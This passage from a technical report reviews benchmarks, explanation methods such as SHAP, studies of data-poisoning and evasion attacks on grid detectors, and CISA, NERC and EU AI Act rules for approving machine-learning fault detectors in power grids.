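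The dataset also contains no attacks. Random noise and missing channels are a poor substitute for deliberate perturbations, as the comparisons with gradient noise showed. Anyone can download PROTECT-90, so a tester could add falsified readings, for instance at one relay position, and count false and missed trips under the same cap.

*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, fills some of the gaps. It offers simulated data from four grids between 20 and 345 kV, with fixed divisions into training and test episodes. Some tests use conditions that differ from those in training, and others apply a model to a grid it wasn't trained on. Models could often still detect faults on a new grid, but their ability to locate faults transferred much less well.

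EvEMTBench also includes switching events, but its main fault-detection task leaves them out and takes all its fault-free windows from episodes that contain a fault. Another task counts harmless switching, along with faults, as an event to be detected. To measure how often a model mistakes switching for a fault, a relay manufacturer would have to count those errors in the task that sorts events into 23 classes.

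## Explaining a detector's decisions: a safeguard that can be attacked

Benchmark tests can show how often a learned detector is wrong, but not why. Explanation methods try to show why by estimating how much each input contributed to a decision. Most are post-hoc, meaning they analyse a trained model without changing it.

SHAP, a widely used explanation method, divides a model's output among its inputs. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists SHAP's uses on power grids, which include assessing stability and diagnosing risks on transmission lines. Researchers have also used explanation methods to make alarms about false data easier to understand.

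### Dividing a score between two inputs

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the detector's inputs and the winnings are its score.

Suppose a detector uses one current and one voltage measurement and gives a recording a fault score of 0.90, while its average score over many recordings is 0.10. To find how much each input contributed to the score, a program keeps each one in turn, replaces the other with values from other recordings, and averages the resulting scores.

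| Inputs known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Current only | 0.50 |
| Voltage only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The current adds 0.40 if it comes first (0.50 − 0.10) and 0.70 if it comes second (0.90 − 0.20). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The voltage adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The starting score and the two Shapley values add up to the detector's output (0.10 + 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.90).

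For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Six inputs have 64 combinations, but 34 have about 17 billion, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

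Filling in the missing inputs can also create impossible combinations of measurements, such as the current of a short circuit with the voltage of a healthy line. The detector was not trained on such combinations, so its scores for them may be unreliable, and the Shapley values depend on those scores.

### What an engineer could learn

An explanation can reveal that a detector depends on something it shouldn't, such as a single irradiance sensor or an artefact of a simulation. With Hassan and colleagues' simulated solar faults, an engineer who saw a high attribution for the voltage ratio would know that the detector may have learned the simulation's fixed formula, which real faults don't follow.

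*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies SHAP to a neural network that detects electrical faults from six inputs. The current in phase A had the most influence, with an average attribution of 0.13. The physics of a three-phase line gives no reason for phase A to matter more than the other phases, so an engineer would want to check whether the training data had more faults on that phase.

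In one of the paper's examples, the attributions seemed to point to a fault, but the network's answer was wrong. Attributions show how the inputs affected the score. They can help someone find the reason for an error, but they don't show which answers are wrong.

### Explanations in an attacker's hands

Information that helps an engineer find a weakness can also help an attacker. Sánchez Collado (2026) examined this risk in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The dissertation surveys 34 earlier studies of attacks on smart-grid models. Only one of them had used explanations, and Sánchez Collado co-authored it.

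Most of the dissertation's use cases concern intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Others involve cameras that read indicator lights on industrial equipment and a model that recognises power-quality disturbances, such as voltage dips. This model is the closest to a fault detector. It sorts waveforms of 640 samples into 17 classes, including normal operation.

To test whether explanations help an attacker corrupt training data, Sánchez Collado ranked the 640 samples by importance, added noise to the top quarter in the training data, retrained the model and tested it on clean data. The rankings came from three methods: SHAP, LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour near one input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through a neural network's layers. For comparison, Sánchez Collado also added noise to randomly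 chosen samples. The ± figures show the spread of the results.

| Samples altered | Number | Accuracy | Disturbances classified as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.2% | 26 ± 5 |
| Random choice | 160 | 69.5% | 1,063 ± 743 |
| Top quarter by SHAP | 160 | 79.7% | 1,056 ± 840 |
| Top quarter by LRP | 160 | 47.8% | 189 ± 213 |
| Top quarter by LIME | 160 | 38.9% | 141 ± 120 |
| Chosen by both SHAP and LRP | 43 | 97.1% | 276 ± 372 |

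LIME or LRP would have helped an attacker who wanted to make the model useless. For hiding disturbances, SHAP was no better than a random choice, and LIME and LRP were worse. The dissertation emphasises the bottom row, where the number of hidden disturbances rose by 962% while accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points, which would make the attack stealthy. This result doesn't show that the explanations made the difference, because the spread is larger than the average and there was no test with 43 randomly chosen samples.

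The evidence is stronger for an intrusion detector that monitors digitised current and voltage readings inside a substation. With clean training data, the detector classified 81 attacks as normal. Adding noise to eight random features in that data raised the number to 97, and adding it to the eight features that SHAP ranked highest raised it to 194, while overall accuracy stayed at about 99%. Results varied little between runs. However, SHAP and another ranking method apparently chose the same eight features, so altering the union of the two sets should have had the same effect as altering their overlap. The dissertation reports 83 missed attacks for the union and 190 for the overlap, a difference that the choice of features can't explain.

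A third detector, which monitors control messages, never classified an attack as normal under any of these methods, and its accuracy stayed above 98%. How much explanations help an attacker evidently depends on the model and its data.

Explanations also helped in attacking two trained models that monitored traffic between controllers and simulated wind, solar and battery plants. SHAP showed that a random forest relied heavily on the device address in each message. Sánchez Collado applied the same change to each of the 15 possible pairs of inputs, and changing the highest-ranked pair did the most damage. In a related test on the top two inputs, the forest's detection of flooding attacks fell from 94.8% to 1.0%, although its detection of altered data rose from 88.9% to 100%. These tests changed the models' input numbers but didn't produce working network traffic, which would be harder.

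### Would secrecy help?

Sánchez Collado is mainly concerned that explanations produced for auditors or other outsiders could reach attackers. Each explanation reveals something about how the model works, and a large collection might make the model easier to copy. The experiments provide little direct evidence of this risk, because the attacker generally calculated the explanations from the model itself.

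In one case, an attacker without access to the model trained an imitation of it, then used explanations of the imitation to decide how to corrupt the original's training data. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 68.4%. An operator who kept all explanations secret would still have been vulnerable. The test included no unguided attack for comparison, and the attacker finished the imitation before using the explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations speed up copying. Another attack hid a stolen model's details in images, and the version guided by explanations performed worst.

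Restricting who can see explanations is still sensible, since it has few drawbacks and withholds information from an outsider who can't build a good imitation of the model. A more ambitious defence is to make the model rely less on a few inputs. Sánchez Collado randomised the device address on each connection, a form of moving target defence. The forest's accuracy on ordinary data fell from 99% to 95%, and attributions for the length of the message content rose sevenfold. But the address remained the most important input, and its average attribution fell only from 0.021 to 0.019.

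The dissertation calls this a significant improvement in robustness, but accuracy under a deliberate attack was only 13%. The detector was still unsafe even though its attributions had become more evenly spread, so an even spread is poor evidence that a model can resist manipulation.

### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can also be wrong, by accident or by design. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built strongly biased classifiers whose explanations looked harmless. LIME and SHAP both query a model with artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can make the model behave well on those inputs and badly on real ones. The study's datasets included COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. The result doesn't show how easily someone could do the same with a fault detector, but it does mean that a buyer shouldn't accept a supplier's SHAP charts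 as proof of what a detector relies on. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such deception.

Explanation methods can also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. In the power-quality experiment, SHAP and LRP each selected 160 of the 640 samples, and 43 samples were in both selections. Two random selections of that size would share 40 on average (160 × 160 / 640). SHAP and LIME shared 39, also about what chance would produce, while LRP and LIME shared 60.

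An engineer using SHAP and LIME to find which samples mattered would have got very different results, with nothing to indicate which was more accurate. The two methods could still have picked out the same part of the wave, because neighbouring samples of a waveform carry much the same information.

### A test that controlled for leakage

Hoque and colleagues, whose attack experiments were described earlier, call their detector of grid cyberattacks interpretable. It is a random forest of 300 trees, too many for anyone to follow by reading, and the team uses SHAP to explain its decisions. The detector's 34 inputs summarise electrical measurements and network traffic over a half-second window. The main dataset has 1,529 of these windows, covering normal operation and five kinds of attack.

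Neighbouring windows are nearly alike, so the team divided the data in four ways, each stricter than the last:

| Division of the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Windows shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Blocks of time kept whole | 0.93 |
| Trained on earlier windows, tested on the next block, at eight points in time | 0.88 |
| Trained on the first 75% of each recording, tested on the last 25% | 0.80 |

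The drop from 0.96 to 0.93 comes from removing near-copies, and most of the remaining drop comes from conditions that changed during the recordings. Four other types of model also did worse when tested on later data. The one designed to use the order of events scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but dropped the most, to 0.87. How the team divided the data affected the scores more than which of the better models it used.

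Even with the strictest division of the data, a model could score well by recognising the recording session, because the dataset's creators had recorded normal operation and each type of attack in separate sessions. SHAP made this more plausible by ranking the number of messages and their total length as the two most important inputs, since both could reflect how busy the network was that day. The team therefore treats its scores on this dataset as an upper limit. The explanation was useful here because it raised a suspicion, but only new recordings can confirm or rule it out.

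### Attacks missing from the measurements

Some attacks did not change the detector's inputs. On real traffic from a grid control protocol, a detector that read only message headers caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages. It caught only 11% of attacks that changed a reported value, because the value is in the body of the message. Its false-alarm rate was 2.4%.

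Hoque and colleagues then simulated a 14-bus grid to find which measurements reveal which attacks. They set each detector to raise false alarms about 5% of the time, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance.

| Detector's inputs | Unusual message patterns | Crude false readings | False readings consistent with grid physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Mismatch between readings and grid physics | 6% | 99% | 7% |
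| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

No explanation method could have revealed the last kind of attack. SHAP divides a detector's score among its inputs, so it can't show that the decisive information is missing from them. The team's separate alarm for abnormal grid states caught many of these attacks because it used a different check.

### Explain, simplify or test?

Researchers broadly agree that accuracy alone doesn't make a black-box model trustworthy, but they disagree about the remedy. One group wants operators to inspect a model's reasoning before they rely on it. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) argues that explanations make decisions more transparent and build trust, which is especially important for equipment whose failure affects safety and supply. Hoque and colleagues add that opaque detectors make it harder to find the cause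 of an alarm.

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and recommends replacing them with models that people can understand directly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and urges developers to aim for an equally accurate model that people can understand.

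The examples of the device address and the separate recording sessions support the first group, because SHAP showed weaknesses that a high accuracy score had hidden. But SHAP and LIME gave conflicting results, and biased models had harmless-looking explanations, which supports Rudin's objection.

The evidence for readable models is mixed. A short decision tree performed about as well as a random forest on the Réunion roof, but logistic regression missed far more faults than boosted trees on PROTECT-90. Readable models aren't necessarily harder to attack either. In Sánchez Collado's traffic experiment, a linear model with a weight for each input missed every altered attack, including those the forest caught. A readable model is the better choice where it performs as well as a less readable one.

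Testing measures a detector's errors without anyone having to understand its reasoning. It revealed the drop from 0.96 to 0.80, and a control test using only the time of day revealed the shortcut in the Réunion data. But testers can only check for problems they think of, and all four ways Hoque and colleagues divided their data left the separate recording sessions in place. For a detector that trips equipment, measured rates of false and missed trips are still a better basis for approval than a convincing explanation. An explanation also comes too late to stop a relay that acts within milliseconds.

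Explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. If SHAP indicates that a solar detector depends on one irradiance sensor, a tester can freeze or falsify that sensor's readings and count the faults the detector misses, which gives a valid result even if the explanation was wrong.

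## What security agencies, grid bodies and EU law ask before deployment

For now, the company installing a machine-learning detector mostly decides how thoroughly to test it. Security agencies have issued voluntary advice, and North American grid regulators have concentrated on other risks. The EU's AI Act will impose binding requirements on some detectors starting in December 2027.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

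On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. They included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has four principles for owners of critical infrastructure:

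- Understand AI, including its risks, how developers can build it securely and what staff need to learn.
- Consider whether the plant needs AI, and what it would mean for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
- Establish governance, and test the system thoroughly.
- Build in human oversight and fail-safes.

The advice covers both language models and small pre-trained models that run on local controllers, so it applies to a machine-learning fault detector inside a relay. However, the only companies the agencies thank by name are BP, Cisco and four cybersecurity firms. The agencies don't discuss protective relays, so protection engineers will have to work out many of the details themselves.

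Under the second principle, an owner first asks whether an established technology would meet the need. On PROTECT-90's clean data, a standard formula located faults more accurately than the learned models, so a utility that only needed a fault locator might use the formula instead.

The agencies illustrate this step with a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It must reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its false alarms need only be rare and give enough context to act on. A protection engineer would also need a numerical limit on false alarms. Elsewhere, the agencies sensibly advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

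Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy caused by distribution shift. The agencies recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, using statistics to spot unusual outputs, and keeping a known-good version to restore.

Monitoring outputs works best for a model that makes predictions all the time. A fault detector outputs "no fault" almost continuously, and this would look the same if the detector stopped recognising weak faults. Its owner would learn more by checking whether the measurements still resemble the training data and by periodically feeding in test faults.

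The agencies also advise owners to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. This validation is essential for a fault detector because the new data may contain unnoticed faults.

They list poor explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit. They suggest interpretable models where possible, but leave open whether explanation tools are adequate for OT. The conflicting results from SHAP and LIME justify that caution.

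Owners should also ask several things of suppliers:

- The contract describes the product's AI features and where the supplier hosts the models.
- The supplier tells customers if it discovers that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly.
- The product can work on site without a permanent internet connection.
- The operator can switch AI features off under agreed conditions.

The duty to tell customers would be especially useful for detectors that thousands of inverters share. As with the inverters near Odessa, a manufacturer may correct a flaw only on request, and owners who don't know about the flaw won't ask. The off switch is less straightforward for an arc detector, since using it also removes the fire protection.

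### Safety decisions and human oversight

The agencies write in a table of risks that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. If this advice applied to all machine learning, it would rule out the arc detectors that Huawei and GoodWe already sell, because shutting down an inverter to prevent a fire is a safety decision.

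A narrower reading fits the document better. The sentence follows a warning that models can hallucinate, making up plausible but false information. The agencies also say that small predictive models on some modern controllers perform tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. Still, the same passage warns that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. The advice therefore doesn't forbid a learned detector from opening a breaker, but its owner would need strong evidence that it is reliable.

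DistilBERT, the small language model that Saber, Jafari and colleagues trained to check a relay's measurements, is a borderline case. It classifies recordings and doesn't write text, so hallucination in the usual sense isn't a concern, but it can still misclassify a real fault and block a necessary trip.

The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Human review is practical for a control-room tool, but a relay acts within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to review its decision, so people can only set limits beforehand and examine the records afterwards. The agencies partly allow for this by suggesting safety thresholds and independent sensor readings for AI that changes control logic. For a detector used in protection, human oversight would mainly mean an engineer deciding whether to approve or withdraw it.

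The agencies recommend returning to conventional automation or manual operation as a fail-safe when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. Manual operation is too slow to clear short circuits, so a machine-learning relay needs a conventional relay as a backup.

### What North American regulators have issued

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine-learning tools for running the grid in real time in November 2024, a year before the joint guidance. The paper contains no requirements. NERC's binding cybersecurity rules are its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which impose stricter controls on systems whose failure would do more damage to the grid.

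NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) reviews whether these standards are still adequate. It finds that most of the OT used to run the grid now falls outside the stricter medium- and high-impact categories. The CIP standard for protecting data links applies only between control centres, so it doesn't cover the links that carry readings from a plant to a control room. This gap directly affects advisory detectors. Many of the protocols on these links have no built-in way to detect altered data. NERC recommends extending the protection, which would make false data injection harder whether or not the receiving software uses machine learning.

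NERC also asked the industry to rank emerging security risks and received 88 responses. The results, which Buchanan (2026) presented in July in *CIP Roadmap*, put supply-chain attacks first, malware second and attacks on AI tools 18th of 21. The low rank may understate the risk to learned detectors, since respondents could have counted a tampered model update as a supply-chain attack. None of the presentation's recommendations is specific to AI. The near-term ones concern stronger login checks for remote access, encryption and cloud services.

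Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of CIP standards, a parallel and more flexible set of rules for cloud and third-party systems. These rules could affect detectors that run on a supplier's servers.

FERC's most prominent recent action on AI concerns its electricity demand. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write reliability rules for computational loads such as data centres. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026), NERC had already committed to filing its first proposals by 31 December 2026. These rules may prevent events like the sudden loss of data-centre load on the PJM grid, but they don't address how a utility should approve a machine-learning fault detector.

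### How engineers approve a relay

Conventional relays go through several stages of testing. In the first, called type testing, a manufacturer or laboratory tests a sample and applies the result to all units of the same design. Type tests follow the international standards series IEC 60255. Some parts of the series cover hardware, such as whether a relay withstands vibration and electrical interference, and others cover individual protection functions.

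For overcurrent protection, one standard curve gives the tripping time t in seconds:

t = 0.14 × T / ((I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, Iₛ is the current setting and T is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With T = 1, the relay should trip after about 10 seconds at twice Iₛ and about 3 seconds at ten times Iₛ. The formula gives the correct trip time for every current above the setting. If the relay is accurate at several points along the curve, a tester has good reason to trust it in between.

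More complex functions need a hardware-in-the-loop test. A computer simulates the grid in real time, and amplifiers feed the simulated voltages and currents to the actual relay. If the relay trips, its signal opens a breaker in the simulation, and the tester can see what happens next.

During commissioning at the substation, engineers check the settings and wiring, inject test currents and confirm that the relay opens the actual breaker. This catches errors that laboratory tests cannot. For example, if an instrument transformer is connected backwards on Saber and colleagues' differential relay, a healthy line carrying 1 kA appears to have a difference of 2 kA between its ends. This exceeds the threshold of about 0.73 kA, so the relay trips.

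Engineers then retest the relay at intervals. NERC's maintenance standard, PRC-005, allows up to 12 years between tests of a digital relay that monitors itself.

A learned detector could pass the hardware tests like any other device. The functional tests are harder to apply because no formula gives its correct behaviour between test points. It might detect faults with resistances of 5 and 15 ohms but miss one of 10 ohms. Testers can try thousands of cases, but they can't be as confident about the cases in between.

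Retraining is also a problem because the type test covered the old weights. When a conventional relay's software is updated, engineers can often identify which functions changed and retest those, but retraining can change any of the model's decisions. A manufacturer that trained a separate model for each site would also have no common design to type-test. Using one model everywhere has risks too, as Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues found when they moved detectors between relay positions.

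A 12-year interval would be too long for a learned detector if the grid around it changed within months. Its owner would need to retest it after any major change to the grid or plant, even if the model had not changed.

### An example: the grid connection of a solar plant

The owner of a 40 MW solar plant might consider a learned detector for the 10 km line that connects the plant to the grid, to find weak faults that the existing relay can miss. The table gives one way to approve the detector. Steps marked "Proposal" are based on the experiments and incidents described earlier, not on a published procedure.

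| Step | What the owner does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the role | Specifies which faults the detector must find, what data it uses and whether it can open the breaker | CISA for setting requirements; proposal for the details |
| 2. List the consequences of failure | Considers false trips, missed trips, late decisions and no output | CISA for adding AI failures to safety procedures; proposal for the four cases |
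| 3. Test with bad data | Removes, freezes, replays and alters readings, first in software and then with hardware in the loop | CISA for the sequence of test environments; proposal for the types of bad data |
| 4. Run in parallel | Feeds the detector live data while only the existing relay can trip | Proposal, consistent with CISA's advice on staged testing |
| 5. Set limits for withdrawal | Decides in advance which errors or conditions will take the detector out of service | CISA for using thresholds; proposal for their values |
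| 6. Keep a conventional fallback | Leaves the existing relay in place and able to work independently | CISA for the fallback; proposal for full independence |
| 7. Approve every update | Repeats the tests after retraining and before the new model can trip | CISA for validating models before deployment; proposal for full re-approval |

The first step should include a limit on false trips per year. The 0.1% cap used on PROTECT-90 is useful for comparing models, but at one decision every 2.5 milliseconds it would allow about 35,000 false outputs a day.

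The consequences of a false trip depend on how many plants use the same model. A trip at one plant removes at most 40 MW, which the grid can easily replace. If 30 similar plants ran the same model and tripped together, the loss could reach 1,200 MW, about the size of the Blue Cut event.

In the third step, the detector should output "no valid data" when readings are missing or outdated. The tests should also include faults that the existing relay tends to miss, since catching them is the reason for buying the detector.

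Parallel running is a good test for false trips. If a detector averages λ false trips a year and they occur independently, the probability of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). At one false trip a year, the probability of none in three years is e^(−3), or about 5%, so the owner would need about three years without a false trip to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one a year.

Thirty plants running the same model could collect three plant-years of data in about five weeks. Those five weeks would cover only one season, though, and a single unusual grid disturbance could affect all the plants at once. A full year at several plants would be better evidence, even if the calculation doesn't require it.

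Parallel running shows much less about missed trips. At the rate PSRC calculated for Chinese high-voltage lines, a 10 km line would have a fault about once every 31 years. To be 95% confident that the detector catches at least 99% of faults, the owner would need to test it on 299 faults without a miss (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Almost all of these would have to be simulated or recorded elsewhere, and the result would apply only to the kinds of fault in the test set.

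If the detector performs well enough, the owner might let it trip the breaker independently of the relay. Either device could then cause a false trip, but a fault would go undetected only if both missed it. If the relay missed 20% of weak faults and the detector missed 10%, both would miss 2% if their errors were independent. If the detector missed only faults that the relay also missed, the figure would be 10%. The owner should therefore measure how often both miss the same fault instead of multiplying the two rates.

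Some conditions, such as old timestamps or measurements outside the tested range, should trigger automatic withdrawal of the detector. Limits based on false trips need more thought because even a reliable detector will occasionally cause one. At an average of one false trip every five years, there is an 18% chance of at least one in any given year but less than a 2% chance of two or more. One false trip would justify an investigation, and two within a year would justify withdrawing the detector.

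A fallback relay is independent of the detector only if the same failure can't disable both. The relay should not depend on the detector's computer, network connection or software updates. The owner should also avoid making the relay less sensitive because the detector has taken over some of its work. Otherwise, withdrawing the detector would leave the line with less protection than it had before the detector was installed.

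Before each update, the owner can run the old and new models on the same recordings and examine every decision that changed. These recordings should include all past errors, so that an update can't bring one back unnoticed. Manufacturers can reduce the risk of a common-mode failure by updating a few plants first and waiting before they update the rest. They should also keep a complete copy of the previous version so that the owner can restore it.

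In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the grid operator PJM describes five needs for successful deployment and four lessons from its own projects. These concern AI in general and don't provide an approval procedure for fault detectors. The US Department of Energy has been assessing where test facilities for AI grid tools fall short, and DISTRIBUTECH's *Control Room of the Future* announced a workshop on the subject for February 2026. Better shared facilities would most help owners of smaller plants, who are unlikely to have a real-time grid simulator.

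### Which detectors the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act reserves most of its technical requirements for high-risk systems. A fault detector could be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It could also be high-risk under Annex III, which includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply.

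The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified the definition of a safety component in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The recitals of the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain the law's purpose and add that the provider determines the intended purpose.

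Recital 55 of the original act explains the critical-infrastructure entry. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A protective relay fits this description, since a line can carry power without one. The recital also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

The table applies these provisions to the kinds of detector described earlier. The classifications are interpretations, and a regulator or court could classify the detectors differently.

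| Detector | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned relay that trips a transmission line or a solar plant's grid connection | High-risk | It protects people and equipment in the electricity supply |
| Learned check that can block a relay's trip | Probably high-risk | It defends against attacks, but an error could leave a dangerous fault in place |
| Control-room alarm for falsified measurements, with no control over equipment | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is solely cybersecurity |
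| Software that finds shaded or dirty panels to improve output | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is efficiency |
| Arc detector in a rooftop inverter | Unclear | It is a safety component, but may not fit either route |

The supplier of a check that blocks trips could argue that the check's only purpose is cybersecurity. But the check can also endanger people by blocking the trip for a real fault. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so the argument for treating the check as a safety component is stronger.

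Panel-monitoring software is harder to classify if its supplier also advertises it for fire prevention, because it then has a safety purpose even if it only sends alerts to a maintenance crew. Two products that use the same model could have different legal status if their suppliers declare different purposes.

An arc detector clearly has a safety purpose, but a household inverter may not count as part of the management and operation of the electricity supply. The product route may not apply either. Annex I doesn't list the low-voltage directive, the EU's main electrical safety law for this kind of equipment. It does list the law on radio equipment, which covers inverters with Wi-Fi. However, the 2026 amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Some learned detectors that already shut down equipment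 could therefore fall outside the high-risk requirements.

### Article 15 and the dates now in force

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and measures to achieve this can include backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, cybersecurity measures must also address corrupted training data and inputs designed to mislead the model, such as the adversarial perturbations used against grid classifiers.

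Article 15 sets no maximum rate of false or missed trips. The EU expects technical standards to provide the details, but they are late, which is one reason it postponed the requirements. Until those standards exist, a provider could declare a high overall accuracy even if its detector often misses rare faults.

The provider of a high-risk system for the electricity supply checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. This self-check is less independent than the type tests that Oelhaf and colleagues describe for conventional relays. A utility can still demand outside tests in its purchase contract.

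A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so a provider could get a retraining plan approved in advance. If the detector can trip a line, the retrained model should still be tested, because following an approved plan doesn't guarantee the result.

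The 2026 amendment also reduces duplication with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's relevant conditions satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the requirements for Annex III systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Requirements for safety components of products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

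Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately owned detector installed in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for many years. It is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant design change. If owners believe it does, they may put off useful updates to avoid the requirements.

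### Planning for the detector's failure

Saman Zonouz, who leads a power-system security laboratory at Georgia Tech, argues that the goal should be a grid that keeps operating safely even when an AI system fails or comes under an attacker's control, rather than an AI system that never fails. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), he calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid".

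Zonouz helped plan a workshop on AI in the electricity system and was to lead its session on cybersecurity and resilience. The US National Academies scheduled the workshop for 26 and 27 October 2026. The National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* describes its purpose as exploring how to integrate AI safely and reliably. The National Academies usually publish proceedings some months after such a workshop.

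At a single plant, his approach supports keeping the conventional relay. Across a region, it also requires the grid operator to know how much generation a shared model could disconnect at once. CISA and its partners advise each owner to keep an inventory of AI components, but one owner's inventory doesn't show what neighbouring plants use. A grid operator could ask every large plant which model and version can trip it, then add up the megawatts each one could disconnect. If the total for one model exceeded the reserve for a sudden loss of generation, the operator could hold more reserve or ask some plants to keep the detector in an advisory role.

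Grid-level resilience doesn't protect everyone near a fault. A grid can easily keep running when a learned detector misses a broken wire on dry ground, but the wire could still electrocute a passer-by. Conventional relays often can't detect such a fault either, so returning to them wouldn't provide that protection. For these faults, the owner also needs measures that don't depend on detection, such as inspecting the line or switching it off when the fire risk is high.
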